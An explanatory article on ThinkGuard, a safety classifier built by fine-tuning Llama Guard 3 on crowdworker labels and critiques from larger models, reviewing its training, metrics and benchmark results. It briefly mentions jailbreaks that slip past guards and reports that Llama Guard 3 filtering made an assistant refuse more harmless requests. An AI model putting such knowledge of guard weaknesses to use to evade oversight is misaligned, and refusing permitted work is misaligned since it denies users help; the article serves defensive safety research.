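# ThinkGuard: a safety classifier trained on written critiques

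## What is a guard model, and what was ThinkGuard meant to improve?

ThinkGuard is a guard model, a separate language model that classifies messages to or from an AI assistant as safe or unsafe. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (*ThinkGuard*, 2025) made it by further training Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta, on safety labels paired with written critiques that explain why a conversation is safe or unsafe. ThinkGuard has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is small compared with the assistants that guard models usually check.

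A guard model is separate from the assistant's main model, and a developer can use it to check both the user's messages and the main model's answers. The guard checks each message before the main model receives it, and if it labels the message "unsafe", the surrounding software can drop the message or send a fixed refusal. The guard can also check each answer before the user sees it, which matters because a harmless-looking question sometimes gets a harmful answer. Neither check changes the main model's parameters.

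A developer can instead train the assistant itself to refuse, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) object in *AEGIS* that this takes enormous resources, requires the developer to specify the harmful content in advance, and still lets attackers get past the refusals. A guard is easier to change. For example, a company that decides to forbid medical advice on its site can add a category to the guard's instructions without changing the assistant.

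Meta does both with its Llama models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that filtering with Llama Guard 3 let fewer harmful answers through but also caused more harmless requests to be refused.

### Llama Guard and the models that followed it

Before late 2023, the obvious tools for this job were those that companies had built to moderate online comments, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, found them a poor fit. None separated the risk in a user's question from the risk in an assistant's answer. Each enforced one fixed policy, and outsiders could use them only through the company's interface, so nobody else could retrain them for a new purpose. They also used much smaller and less capable models than the new chatbots.

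The Meta team used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to moderate conversations. The model's text prompt contains a numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what each one forbids and allows, followed by a conversation and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. The model first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the output is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. In the team's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question gets "safe", and the answer gets "unsafe" and "O3", the code for criminal planning.

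A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability that Llama Guard's first word is "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. Developers can choose how high that score must be before the software blocks anything. They can also change the categories without retraining the model, because the category list is part of the input. To train the model to follow whatever list it receives, the Meta team took some training examples, deleted every category that the conversation violated, and changed the label to "safe". With OpenAI's categories and a few examples in its input, Llama Guard slightly outperformed OpenAI's moderation tool on OpenAI's own test set. Meta's labelled dataset contained 13,997 prompt-and-response pairs, a quarter of which the team held back for testing.

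In 2024, Meta built Llama Guard 2 on a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and switched to 11 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta left out two of the consortium's categories, defamation and elections, because judging them requires up-to-date facts, according to the model card reproduced on Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* page. Llama Guard 3 added both, along with attempts to abuse a code interpreter (a tool an assistant uses to run programs), for a total of 14 categories in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It works in eight languages, according to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page.

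The format of the verdict hardly changed over these versions. Llama Guard 3 still outputs "unsafe" followed by category codes such as "S1,S2". Meta released Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model for text and images, in April 2025, after ThinkGuard. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes the same short output, a label and a list of categories.

Other groups built on Meta's models or competed with them. Ghosh and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA made Aegis Guard by tuning the original Llama Guard on about 11,000 conversations labeled by humans. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their annotators could use an unusual label, "Needs Caution", for conversations that were neither clearly harmful nor clearly fine, and about one in eight conversations in the test set received it. The team therefore trained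 two versions, Aegis Guard Defensive, which treats these conversations as unsafe, and Aegis Guard Permissive, which treats them as safe.

In *WILDGUARD* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues, working mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, addressed a different problem. They tested the existing open guards on 500 prompts, half of them harmful. The guards did decently on plain requests but much worse on jailbreaks, which are adversarial prompts that disguise a request to get it past the safeguards. The group's own guard, WildGuard, answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused.

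Refusal is a separate question because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, the assistant can explain or refuse. Both responses are harmless, but only the explanation is useful. As a filter around a chat model, WildGuard reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%. Unlike the Llama Guard models, it does not name the category of harm.

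### What ThinkGuard's authors wanted to fix

All of these guards go straight from the conversation to a short verdict, and Wen and colleagues saw two faults in that approach. The first is that the guards make errors when harm depends on nuance, as in ambiguous requests and adversarial ones that hide their purpose. People also find such text hard to judge. NVIDIA's annotators agreed with one another only about 74% of the time, even with written guidelines.

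The other fault is that the labels come without reasons. If Llama Guard 3 returns "unsafe" and "S2", the operator can tell that the content was flagged for non-violent crime, but not which sentence triggered the label or how the guard applied the rule. This makes a wrong label hard to spot and harder to contest. Inan and colleagues had already suggested that later tools might add explanations.

In the ThinkGuard experiments, the older guards also failed in cruder ways. Llama Guard 2 sometimes followed its verdict with a long string of repeated "safe"s, and Aegis Guard added fragments of Indian political news.

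ThinkGuard borrows an idea from psychology. Dual-process theories divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind that works through reasons. A classifier that outputs a label in a single step resembles fast thinking. A large model that writes out why a conversation breaks a rule looks more like slow thinking, but it takes far more computation to run on every message. ThinkGuard is a small guard model trained on larger models' critiques in the hope that it would pick up some of that deliberation. The analogy is looser than the paper's subtitle, *Deliberative Slow Thinking Leads to Cautious Guardrails*, suggests, because ThinkGuard gives its label first and writes its critique afterwards.

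Xiaofei Wen, Wenxuan Zhou, Wenjie Jacky Mo and Muhao Chen first posted the ThinkGuard paper in February 2025. It appeared that July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, published with the association's annual meeting in Vienna. Its main result was that ThinkGuard scored higher than Llama Guard 3. The authors also publicly released the model's weights (its trained parameters) under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, with sample code for running it. The *ThinkGuard* page on Hugging Face lists English as the model's only language.

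### Measuring a guard model

Suppose a guard reads 100 conversations, of which 40 are unsafe. It flags 30, and 27 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 27 out of 30, or 0.90. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the guard caught: 27 out of 40, or 0.675. A guard can raise its precision by flagging only blatant cases, or its recall by flagging nearly everything, so researchers combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

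F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.675 / 1.575 ≈ 0.77

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so excellent precision cannot make up for poor recall. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a more lenient measure. It is 0.84 here (27 correct flags and 57 correct passes), and a guard that never flagged anything would still score 0.60. The false positive rate is the share of safe conversations that the guard wrongly flags, here 3 out of 60, or 0.05.

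Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with every class weighted equally. If a guard model scores 0.90 on a common category of harm and 0.30 on a rare one, its macro F1 is 0.60, however few examples the rare category has. Researchers can average scores across several benchmarks in the same way.

All of these figures depend on where the developer sets the threshold, but AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not. To compute it, researchers take the guard's score for each conversation, move the threshold from strict to lenient, plot precision against recall at each setting, and measure the area under the curve. A perfect guard has an AUPRC of 1, while a guard that assigned scores at random would have an AUPRC close to the proportion of conversations that are unsafe, about 0.40 in the example.

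A large gain in F1 doesn't necessarily mean that a guard has become much better at telling harmful text from harmless. When Ghosh and colleagues tuned the original Llama Guard to produce the Defensive version, F1 on NVIDIA's own test set rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941. Llama Guard evidently already ranked the conversations well, and the tuning mostly moved the line between safe and unsafe closer to where NVIDIA's annotators drew it.

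ThinkGuard's authors used four public test sets:

- BeaverTails consists of questions and answers with labels for categories of harm, and one answer can fall under several categories.
- ToxicChat has about 10,000 samples from real exchanges between people and chatbots, which annotators marked as toxic or not by majority vote.
- OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 prompts, each with a yes-or-no flag for every category in OpenAI's policy.
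- WildGuardMix is the WildGuard team's collection of 92,000 examples, and its test portion started from 1,725 prompt-and-response pairs, plain and adversarial, that three people each labelled.

On BeaverTails, a guard is scored on whether it gets the categories right, but on the other three datasets it is scored only on whether it correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe".

ThinkGuard also learned from BeaverTails data, so the other three sets are a better guide to how it performs elsewhere. Training on data from the same set matters a lot here because the sets define "unsafe" differently. BeaverTails has a lower threshold than Meta's policy, as Meta notes in the Llama Guard 2 card on Hugging Face, so a guard that follows Meta's policy will miss many answers that BeaverTails counts as unsafe. When Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on the BeaverTails training set, without critiques, its F1 on a BeaverTails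 test set rose from 0.736 to 0.852, and its false positive rate rose from 0.059 to 0.101.

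## How is ThinkGuard trained, and how does it reach a verdict?

ThinkGuard is trained on labels from people and critiques from larger AI models. The labels come from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). *BeaverTails* took opening questions from conversations in which testers had tried to provoke an AI into harmful behaviour, and generated several answers to each question with Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with weak safeguards. A team of more than 70 crowdworkers then checked the question-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm. They judged each pair as a whole, so a pair with a dangerous question counts as safe if the answer defuses the danger.

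These labels are less reliable than the term "ground truth" suggests. Ji and colleagues released BeaverTails in two sizes. In the larger release, several crowdworkers labelled each pair, and they agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" about 82% of the time. In the smaller release, which has 30,207 pairs, only one crowdworker labelled each pair, though a quality-control team reviewed the work. Wen and colleagues describe BeaverTails as a set of over 30,000 pairs, which matches the smaller release.

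### Writing the critiques

Wen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as teacher models. The latter is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model, R1. They prompted each teacher to act as a judge, gave it the safety guidelines and the conversation, and requested an assessment, a list of violated categories and a detailed explanation in a fixed format. They set the sampling temperature to 0.1, at which a model almost always picks its most probable next word.

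The teachers also received the correct label from BeaverTails, so they justified a crowdworker's decision rather than deciding for themselves whether a conversation was safe. This fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which describes the teachers as doing "slow, step-by-step reasoning before making a prediction".

The finished dataset is a list of four-part examples:

D = {(xᵢ, rᵢ, yᵢ, cᵢ)}, for i = 1 to N

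Here xᵢ is the user's prompt in example i, rᵢ is the assistant's response, yᵢ is the label (safe or unsafe) and cᵢ is the critique. N is the number of examples, which is 15,000 for the best model, the one Wen and colleagues call ThinkGuard. ThinkGuard also learns to list the violated categories, which the notation leaves out.

### Fine-tuning and the loss

The team trained Llama Guard 3-8B on these examples as two-turn conversations, in which the model outputs its label in the first turn and its critique in the second. They used full fine-tuning, which can change all 8 billion parameters, unlike low-rank adaptation. Training went through the data four times, processing one example at a time and updating the parameters after every 32 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 3% of training and then fell gradually.

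Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. The loss for the label is:

L_cls = −Σᵢ yᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, rᵢ)

P(yᵢ | xᵢ, rᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, given the prompt and the response. The yᵢ in front of the logarithm makes sense only as a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for the other one, so each example simply contributes minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss for a critique is:

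L_critique = −Σₜ log P(cₜ | c₍<t₎, x, r, y)

A token is a word or a piece of a word. cₜ is the token at position t in the critique, and c₍<t₎ stands for all the critique tokens before it. The total adds the two losses with equal weight:

L = L_cls + L_critique

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss on the label is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If the critique has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss on the critique is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 ≈ 1.02, so the total loss is 1.24.

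Real critiques are much longer than three tokens. A critique of 150 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, would add about 33 to the loss, 150 times as much as the label. As the formula stands, then, most of the loss comes from the wording of the explanation and very little from the decision the guard is built to make.

The y in the critique loss is the BeaverTails label, regardless of what the model would have answered. ThinkGuard is therefore trained only on explanations of labels that the dataset counts as correct.

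### How can a critique improve a label that comes before it?

The model processes text from left to right, so it can't use the critique when it produces the label. But the same parameters produce both. In the earlier example, an assistant suggests stealing a tiger from the zoo. To give the word "theft" a high probability in the critique, the model needs internal states that represent the stealing when it processes the assistant's answer. If those states are missing, the critique loss is high, and training adjusts the parameters that compute them. The label depends on the same states, so it can improve too, and the improvement remains when the model writes no critique.

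Experiments on other tasks support this account. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small language models to answer commonsense questions, with rationales from a larger model. On one question set, GPT-2 got 63.1% right after training on answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale before the answer and 70.9% with the rationale after it. Placing the rationale after the answer gave the best results for all three models on all three question sets.

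Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words of each rationale into nonsense. GPT-2 still scored 69.6% when the shuffled rationale came after the answer, but only 34.6% when it came before. A rationale that follows the answer evidently doesn't have to be a chain of reasoning to help, since a few words linking the question to the answer were enough in these experiments.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on safety classification. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to label prompts safe or unsafe and then add a one-sentence reason, which a larger model had written given the correct label. With full fine-tuning, adding reasons raised balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on safe and unsafe prompts) from 81.3% to 82.6% on data like the training data, which could be chance. Balanced accuracy rose much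 more on unfamiliar data, from 77.8% to 86.3% on ToxicChat and from 57.7% to 68.7% on a set of synthetic jailbreaks and plain requests.

With low-rank adaptation, the reasons added 4.0 points on familiar data, and Alderete and colleagues took that gain apart by swapping the reasons for other text. One fixed sentence, repeated after every label, added nothing. Reasons borrowed from other prompts kept 42% of the gain, or 60% when the other prompt had the same label. So a good part of the benefit came from what a reason said about its own prompt, but a good part did not. (The 4.0 points may flatter the method, because the model without reasons scored 1.67 points higher at a different learning rate.)

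Training on someone else's reasons may help through regularisation, which means making it harder for a model to memorise its training examples. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) favour this explanation in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate the quality of conversations, and explanations lowered its error in all 18 settings. Some random sequences of words from the explanations' vocabulary also helped. A fixed sentence hardly affects training after the first few hundred steps, because a model has learned it by then.

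A higher score after training on critiques would not by itself show that ThinkGuard had absorbed the teachers' reasoning, because Wen and colleagues compared critiques with no critiques, but not with shuffled critiques or critiques of other conversations.

### From conversation to verdict

After training, ThinkGuard produces its output in three steps:

1. ŷ = argmax P(y | x, r)
2. k̂ = argmax P(k | x, r, ŷ)
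3. ĉ = argmax P(c | x, r, ŷ, k̂)

"Argmax" means the option with the highest probability, and a hat marks the model's own output. The model first chooses the label ŷ from the prompt and response alone. If the label is "unsafe", it then chooses the set of violated categories k̂. The critique ĉ comes last and depends on both the label and the categories.

The sample output on Hugging Face follows this order, but all three parts arrive in one reply rather than two turns. In the sample, the user asks why old people smell so bad, and the assistant blames dry skin, illness and missed baths. ThinkGuard outputs "unsafe", then the categories for discrimination and hate speech, then a critique. The part of the critique shown only restates the category names.

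Because the label comes first, an operator can stop the model before it generates any more text. An operator could also run the guard on every message and request critiques only for verdicts that someone disputes.

Because ThinkGuard writes the label before the critique, the critique cannot correct the label. If ThinkGuard wrongly labels a harmless message "unsafe", that label becomes part of the input for the critique. The training data contained no critiques that disagreed with their labels, so the model will probably write a fluent justification of the wrong label.

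Alderete and colleagues measured something close to this. They removed the verdict words from their model's reasons and had a classifier guess the verdict from what remained. The classifier's guesses matched the model's verdicts about 97% of the time, but those verdicts were right only about 83% of the time. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have come with reasons that supported them. For a person reviewing ThinkGuard's decisions, a convincing critique is weak evidence that the label is right. Critiques may still be useful, since a poor argument is easier to spot than a wrong label given without reasons.

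### Label first or critique first?

Wen and colleagues tested the order directly. They trained versions of the model that wrote the critique before the label and compared them on BeaverTails with versions that gave the label first:

| Training examples | Order | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | Rationale-first | 67.2 | 71.0 | 60.9 |
| 9,000 | Label-first | 69.9 | 69.9 | 62.6 |
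| 15,000 | Rationale-first | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| 15,000 | Label-first | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |

The authors' conclusion that label-first training is consistently better is slightly too strong, because the rationale-first model had the higher F1 with 9,000 examples. They also report only one run of each version. When Alderete and colleagues repeated their own training with different random seeds, accuracy typically varied by about 1.5 points, so the 0.6-point lead in F1 at 15,000 examples is weak evidence. The 7.1-point lead in macro F1 is harder to attribute to chance, though macro F1 is less stable because rare categories count for a lot in it.

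How the teachers wrote the critiques may explain the result. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict dementia from medical histories, using rationales that a larger model had written after seeing the correct outcome. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease a higher score than one who doesn't. One model's ROC-AUC was 0.782 with labels alone, 0.738 with the rationale before the label and 0.814 with the same rationale after it. A second model's was 0.771, 0.676 and 0.788 in the same three conditions.

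A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales and found them good. Su and colleagues suggest that the problem is a mismatch between training and use. The rationale-first model is trained on explanations written with the answer already known, but in use it has to write an explanation before it has the answer. Errors in that explanation can then lead it to the wrong label.

ThinkGuard's critiques were also written to justify a known label, so its test of whether the critique should come before or after the verdict is probably better evidence about that kind of critique than about whether a guard should think before deciding. Other guard models, such as GuardReasoner, write out their reasoning before every verdict.

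### Is this slow thinking?

ThinkGuard is not a slow-thinking system in the sense that most AI researchers give the term, because it gives its verdict before its critique. Wen and colleagues cite Min, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve* describes slow-thinking systems as ones that "engage in an extended thinking process before responding to a query". *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) has more fitting names for the two kinds of training: "Reason" when the rationale precedes the label, and "Explain" when it follows. ThinkGuard's training is the "Explain" kind.

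### When a critique defends a label it misreads

One of the paper's examples shows how a teacher's critique can go wrong. A user asks how to get on a subway without paying, and the assistant describes how to use an unstaffed exit or run through a turnstile before it closes. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model starts its output from an assessment it was given, which is "unsafe" under "violence, aiding and abetting, incitement".

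The model's draft reasoning soon describes fare evasion as a form of theft. It then gives a tentative reason for counting the conversation as violent: "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations". By the end, this has become a claim that helping someone dodge a fare "can be linked to violence if things escalate".

The crowdworker's label is defensible even though the conversation contains no violence. "Violence, Aiding and Abetting, Incitement" is a single category in BeaverTails, and Ji and colleagues explain that it covers detailed instructions for crimes that involve no physical force. The teacher treated "violence" as a separate label and made up a justification for it. Its final explanation also places the conversation under financial crime, a different BeaverTails category that was not in the assessment it was given.

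GPT-4o also applied categories too loosely. For a conversation about where to buy a slave, it listed "Human Trafficking", which is not among the 14 categories, and "Child Abuse", on the grounds that trafficking often involves children. A student model trained on such text could learn loose associations between categories along with sound ones.

Wen and colleagues present both outputs as examples of the larger models' weaknesses, saying that GPT-4o overgeneralises and the DeepSeek model writes too much. They do not say whether ThinkGuard's training data included the DeepSeek model's draft reasoning or only its final explanations. They mention filtering the critiques but do not explain how, and they do not report having people check them.

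They do acknowledge the general risk in their limitations section, where they write that ThinkGuard depends on the quality of its critiques and may inherit biases or inconsistencies if these are incomplete or don't match the safety guidelines. The other limitation they state is the computation it needs. A label takes a few tokens, but a critique can take hundreds, and each token requires another pass through the model, so a guard that explains every verdict is slower and more expensive to run than one that only classifies. They leave better critiques and more efficient training methods to future work.

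## How much better is ThinkGuard than earlier guard models, and what do the critiques add?

ThinkGuard scored far higher than Llama Guard 3, the model it started from, but most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, not the critiques. On the BeaverTails dataset, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 81.2% and macro F1 from 49.4 to 76.4. Wen and colleagues report these gains as 16.1% and 27.0%, but they are percentage points. ThinkGuard's training labels also came from BeaverTails, so the scores partly reflect how well it learned that dataset's definition of harm.

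The team also tested the guards on three datasets that ThinkGuard was not trained on. The table gives F1 on all four datasets. The GPT-4o scores are for the version that writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before its verdict. The label-only model is Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on BeaverTails labels without critiques.

| Model | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix | Average |
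|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 63.5 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 83.9 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Label-only model | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| ThinkGuard | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 74.8 |

ThinkGuard has the best average, 75.0 across its four scores (the paper mistakenly gives 74.8). Fine-tuning on labels alone brought Llama Guard 3 level with WildGuard, the best of the earlier guards in the comparison, and adding critiques put it ahead. Retraining seems to have been necessary, because when Wen and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples into Llama Guard 3's prompt, its average fell to 62.8.

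ThinkGuard also beat its teacher models in accuracy on BeaverTails, scoring 81.2% against 69.0% for GPT-4o with chain of thought and 73.9% for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. ThinkGuard had the advantage of training on 15,000 of the crowdworkers' labels, while the teachers had trained on none. GPT-4o with chain of thought had a higher macro F1 than ThinkGuard, at 80.7.

### How much of the gain comes from the critiques?

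ThinkGuard and the label-only model have the same base model and label source, so the difference in their performance is the best available estimate of what the critiques contributed.

| Measure | Llama Guard 3 | Label-only model | ThinkGuard | Critiques' share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails accuracy | 65.2 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 13% |
| BeaverTails macro F1 | 49.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 4% |
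| Average F1, four datasets | 64.4 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 24% |
| Average AUPRC, four datasets | 75.1 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 58% |

Of the 27-point headline gain in macro F1, then, 26 points came from training on the labels.

Fine-tuning improved AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, much less than F1. On BeaverTails, label-only training raised F1 by 19.2 points but AUPRC by only 3.1, from 87.9 to 91.0. As when NVIDIA tuned the original Llama Guard, much of the effect of fine-tuning was to shift the line between safe and unsafe, and an operator could have got some of the same benefit by lowering the threshold. The average gain in AUPRC was 4.0 points, and more than half of it came from the critiques.

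The critiques' benefit was also uneven. ThinkGuard beat the label-only model by 7.5 points of F1 and 6.2 of AUPRC on ToxicChat, and by 4.9 and 4.3 on WildGuardMix. On BeaverTails, however, it was 1.4 points behind on F1 and almost level on AUPRC. So the critiques helped most outside the training data, as written reasons did in the experiments by Alderete and colleagues.

The OpenAI Moderation dataset is an exception to this pattern. ThinkGuard scored 0.2 points of F1 and 1.4 points of AUPRC below the label-only model on it, and 1.8 points of F1 below the original Llama Guard 3. This may be because BeaverTails was labeled to a strict standard, which would cause more false alarms on a dataset whose annotators were more tolerant.

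Wen and colleagues overstate these results in a few places. They write that ThinkGuard improves on Llama Guard 3 "across all datasets", which is wrong for OpenAI Moderation. They also say that the label-only model struggles on OpenAI Moderation, although it did slightly better there than ThinkGuard. They take the gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix as evidence of robustness to adversarial prompts, but ToxicChat, which they describe as adversarially crafted, consists of samples from real conversations with chatbots. WildGuardMix does include jailbreaks, but the paper doesn't give a separate score for them, so this experiment can't show whether the critiques help against jailbreaks, although they may well do so.

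### More data or more explanation?

Wen and colleagues also trained both models on smaller samples of BeaverTails. ThinkGuard led slightly in F1 and macro F1 with 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and the team reports that the gap widened beyond 9,000. They conclude that critiques help a model learn more from additional data.

The scores at 15,000 examples give this conclusion little support. The label-only model had the higher F1 by then (83.7 against 82.3), and ThinkGuard led by only one point in macro F1. Wen and colleagues read the lower macro F1 as a sign that the label-only model has trouble with rare kinds of harm, but a one-point difference is weak evidence for that.

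The number of examples mattered far more than the critiques. Increasing it from 9,000 to 15,000 raised ThinkGuard's F1 by 12.4 points and its macro F1 by 13.8. The experiment used at most about half of the smaller BeaverTails release, so it doesn't show whether critiques would still help a team that could use more labeled examples.

### How far can the comparison be trusted?

On BeaverTails, Wen and colleagues scored WildGuard only on its safe-or-unsafe verdict, while the other models also had to name the right category of harm. ThinkGuard led WildGuard by 3.4 points of F1 and 0.6 points of accuracy, and its lead would probably have been larger if both had been scored the same way.

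The category rule could also have exaggerated the gain over Llama Guard 3, which was trained on Meta's categories rather than those of BeaverTails, but the effect seems modest. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) list an F1 of 67.8 for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails when only the safe-or-unsafe verdict counts, compared with 64.5 in the ThinkGuard paper. The rule applied equally to ThinkGuard and the label-only model, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

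Wen and colleagues report only one score per model and don't measure how much the scores would change if they repeated the training, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of this variation in *REALGUARD*, where they trained their own 8-billion-parameter guard three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of its F1 was 1.7 points on ToxicChat, 0.8 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.2 on both BeaverTails and the requests in WildGuard's test set. Their training method was different, so these figures may not apply exactly to ThinkGuard. Even so, ThinkGuard's gains of 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 points on WildGuardMix look too large to be luck, while its 0.2-point loss on OpenAI Moderation could easily be chance. The differences on BeaverTails are harder to interpret, because F1 fell by 1.4 points while accuracy rose by 2.1, and neither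 change is much larger than the variation between seeds that Alderete and colleagues found.

The paper also reports inconsistent gains on ToxicChat. Its text and conclusion put the gain over Llama Guard 3 at 14.1 points, but its results table shows a gain of 20.1 points, from 43.4 for Llama Guard 3 to 63.5 for ThinkGuard. Label-only training accounts for 12.6 of those points and the critiques for 7.5.

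ToxicChat scores are a poor basis for comparing papers because the same model's score varies widely between them. Llama Guard 3 scores 43.4 in Wen and colleagues, 48.4 in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), 53.1 in Sai and colleagues and 54.0 in Liu and colleagues. GPT-4o with chain of thought scores 50.4 in the ThinkGuard paper but 73.4 in Sai and colleagues, even though Wen and Chen worked on both papers. The set-ups must have differed, perhaps in the prompts or the part of the dataset used. But on OpenAI Moderation, the four scores for Llama Guard 3 all lie between 77.2 and 79.7.

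Besides accuracy, Wen and colleagues compare the guards on five practical qualities: stable output, adaptability to new guidelines, concise answers, detailed categories and the ability to explain. Only ThinkGuard is rated as having all five. However, the label-only model lacks only explanations, so ordinary fine-tuning was enough to stabilise Llama Guard 3's output. The ratings are based on examples, not measured rates. The team did not measure whether ThinkGuard's critiques are accurate or help a human reviewer, although the lack of explanations was one of the two faults they set out to fix.

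### Do other experiments find the same benefit?

Na (2026) objects in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that ThinkGuard and similar projects don't properly test the same base model with and without reasoning, so their gains might come from better data or a better base model. This is too harsh on ThinkGuard, which does make such a comparison with its label-only model. But the comparison is only one run on one base model, and the ThinkGuard paper doesn't separately describe the label-only model's training settings.

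A similar experiment in *DT-Guard* (2026) had the opposite result. DT-Guard is a 4-billion-parameter guard that learns from rationales but outputs only labels when in use. Trained without rationales, it had an average F1 of 85.6 across tests of prompts and responses. Training with a rationale for every example lowered this to 82.8. Rationales helped only when the team used them selectively, on all the borderline examples and half of the rest, and then by only 0.4 points.

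The DT-Guard paper attributes this result to a mismatch between training and use. DT-Guard's rationales come before the verdict, so a model always trained with them is never trained to give a verdict without one. Label-first training avoids this problem, so the result is weak evidence against ThinkGuard's critiques. It does show that adding explanations to the training data doesn't always help.

### An outside test

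Few other teams have tested ThinkGuard. Sai and colleagues compare their guard with 20 others but leave out ThinkGuard, although two of the three researchers helped create it. *YuFeng-XGuard* describes another guard that gives its label before its explanation, and also leaves ThinkGuard out of its comparison.

Liu and colleagues, at Xiamen University and the University of Science and Technology of China, did include it. They scored guards on three tasks: detecting harmful user requests, assistant refusals, and harmful assistant responses. Each score in the table is an average F1 over several datasets, weighted toward larger datasets. The last column shows the average time a guard takes to give its verdict on a message.

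| Guard | Requests | Refusals | Responses | Time to verdict (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 68.8 | – | 65.1 | 29.0 |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| ThinkGuard-8B | 78.8 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 37.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 80.2 | – | 79.1 | 33.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.0 | 89.9 | 81.0 | 792.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 83.7 | 90.7 | 79.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 76.5 | 90.7 | 81.3 | 63.6 |

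Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label for controversial content. Its loose setting treats such content as safe, and its strict setting treats it as unsafe.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that ThinkGuard is much better than Llama Guard 3, by 10.0 points on requests and 14.4 on responses. Their results for single datasets were also similar to those in the ThinkGuard paper. ThinkGuard led by 19.1 points on ToxicChat, compared with 20.1 in the paper, and trailed by 1.8 on OpenAI Moderation, the same as in the paper. However, they didn't test a label-only model, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from the critiques.

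Most of the gain on requests came from catching more harmful ones. ThinkGuard's recall was 83.3%, against 63.4% for Llama Guard 3, but its accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so it most likely also flagged more harmless requests. On responses, the largest gains were on BeaverTails (18.6 points) and SafeRLHF (20.0 points), two datasets from overlapping groups of researchers. Together they make up nearly two thirds of the response examples. ThinkGuard led by about 2 points or less on the responses from HarmBench and XSTest, two other safety benchmarks.

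ThinkGuard may not actually outperform GPT-4o on ToxicChat, although the original paper reports a 13-point advantage. Liu and colleagues report a ToxicChat score of 73.1 for ThinkGuard, while Sai and colleagues report 73.4 for GPT-4o with chain of thought. Their two versions of the test have the same number of examples and give nearly the same scores for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

Newer guards did better than ThinkGuard overall, averaging 84.0 (GuardReasoner) and 84.5 (Qwen3Guard in the loose setting) over the three tasks, against ThinkGuard's 78.6. Much of that deficit comes from refusals, which ThinkGuard's original training didn't cover. On requests and responses alone, ThinkGuard averaged 79.2 and GuardReasoner 81.0. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they got refusal labels from ThinkGuard, or whether they retrained it to produce them.

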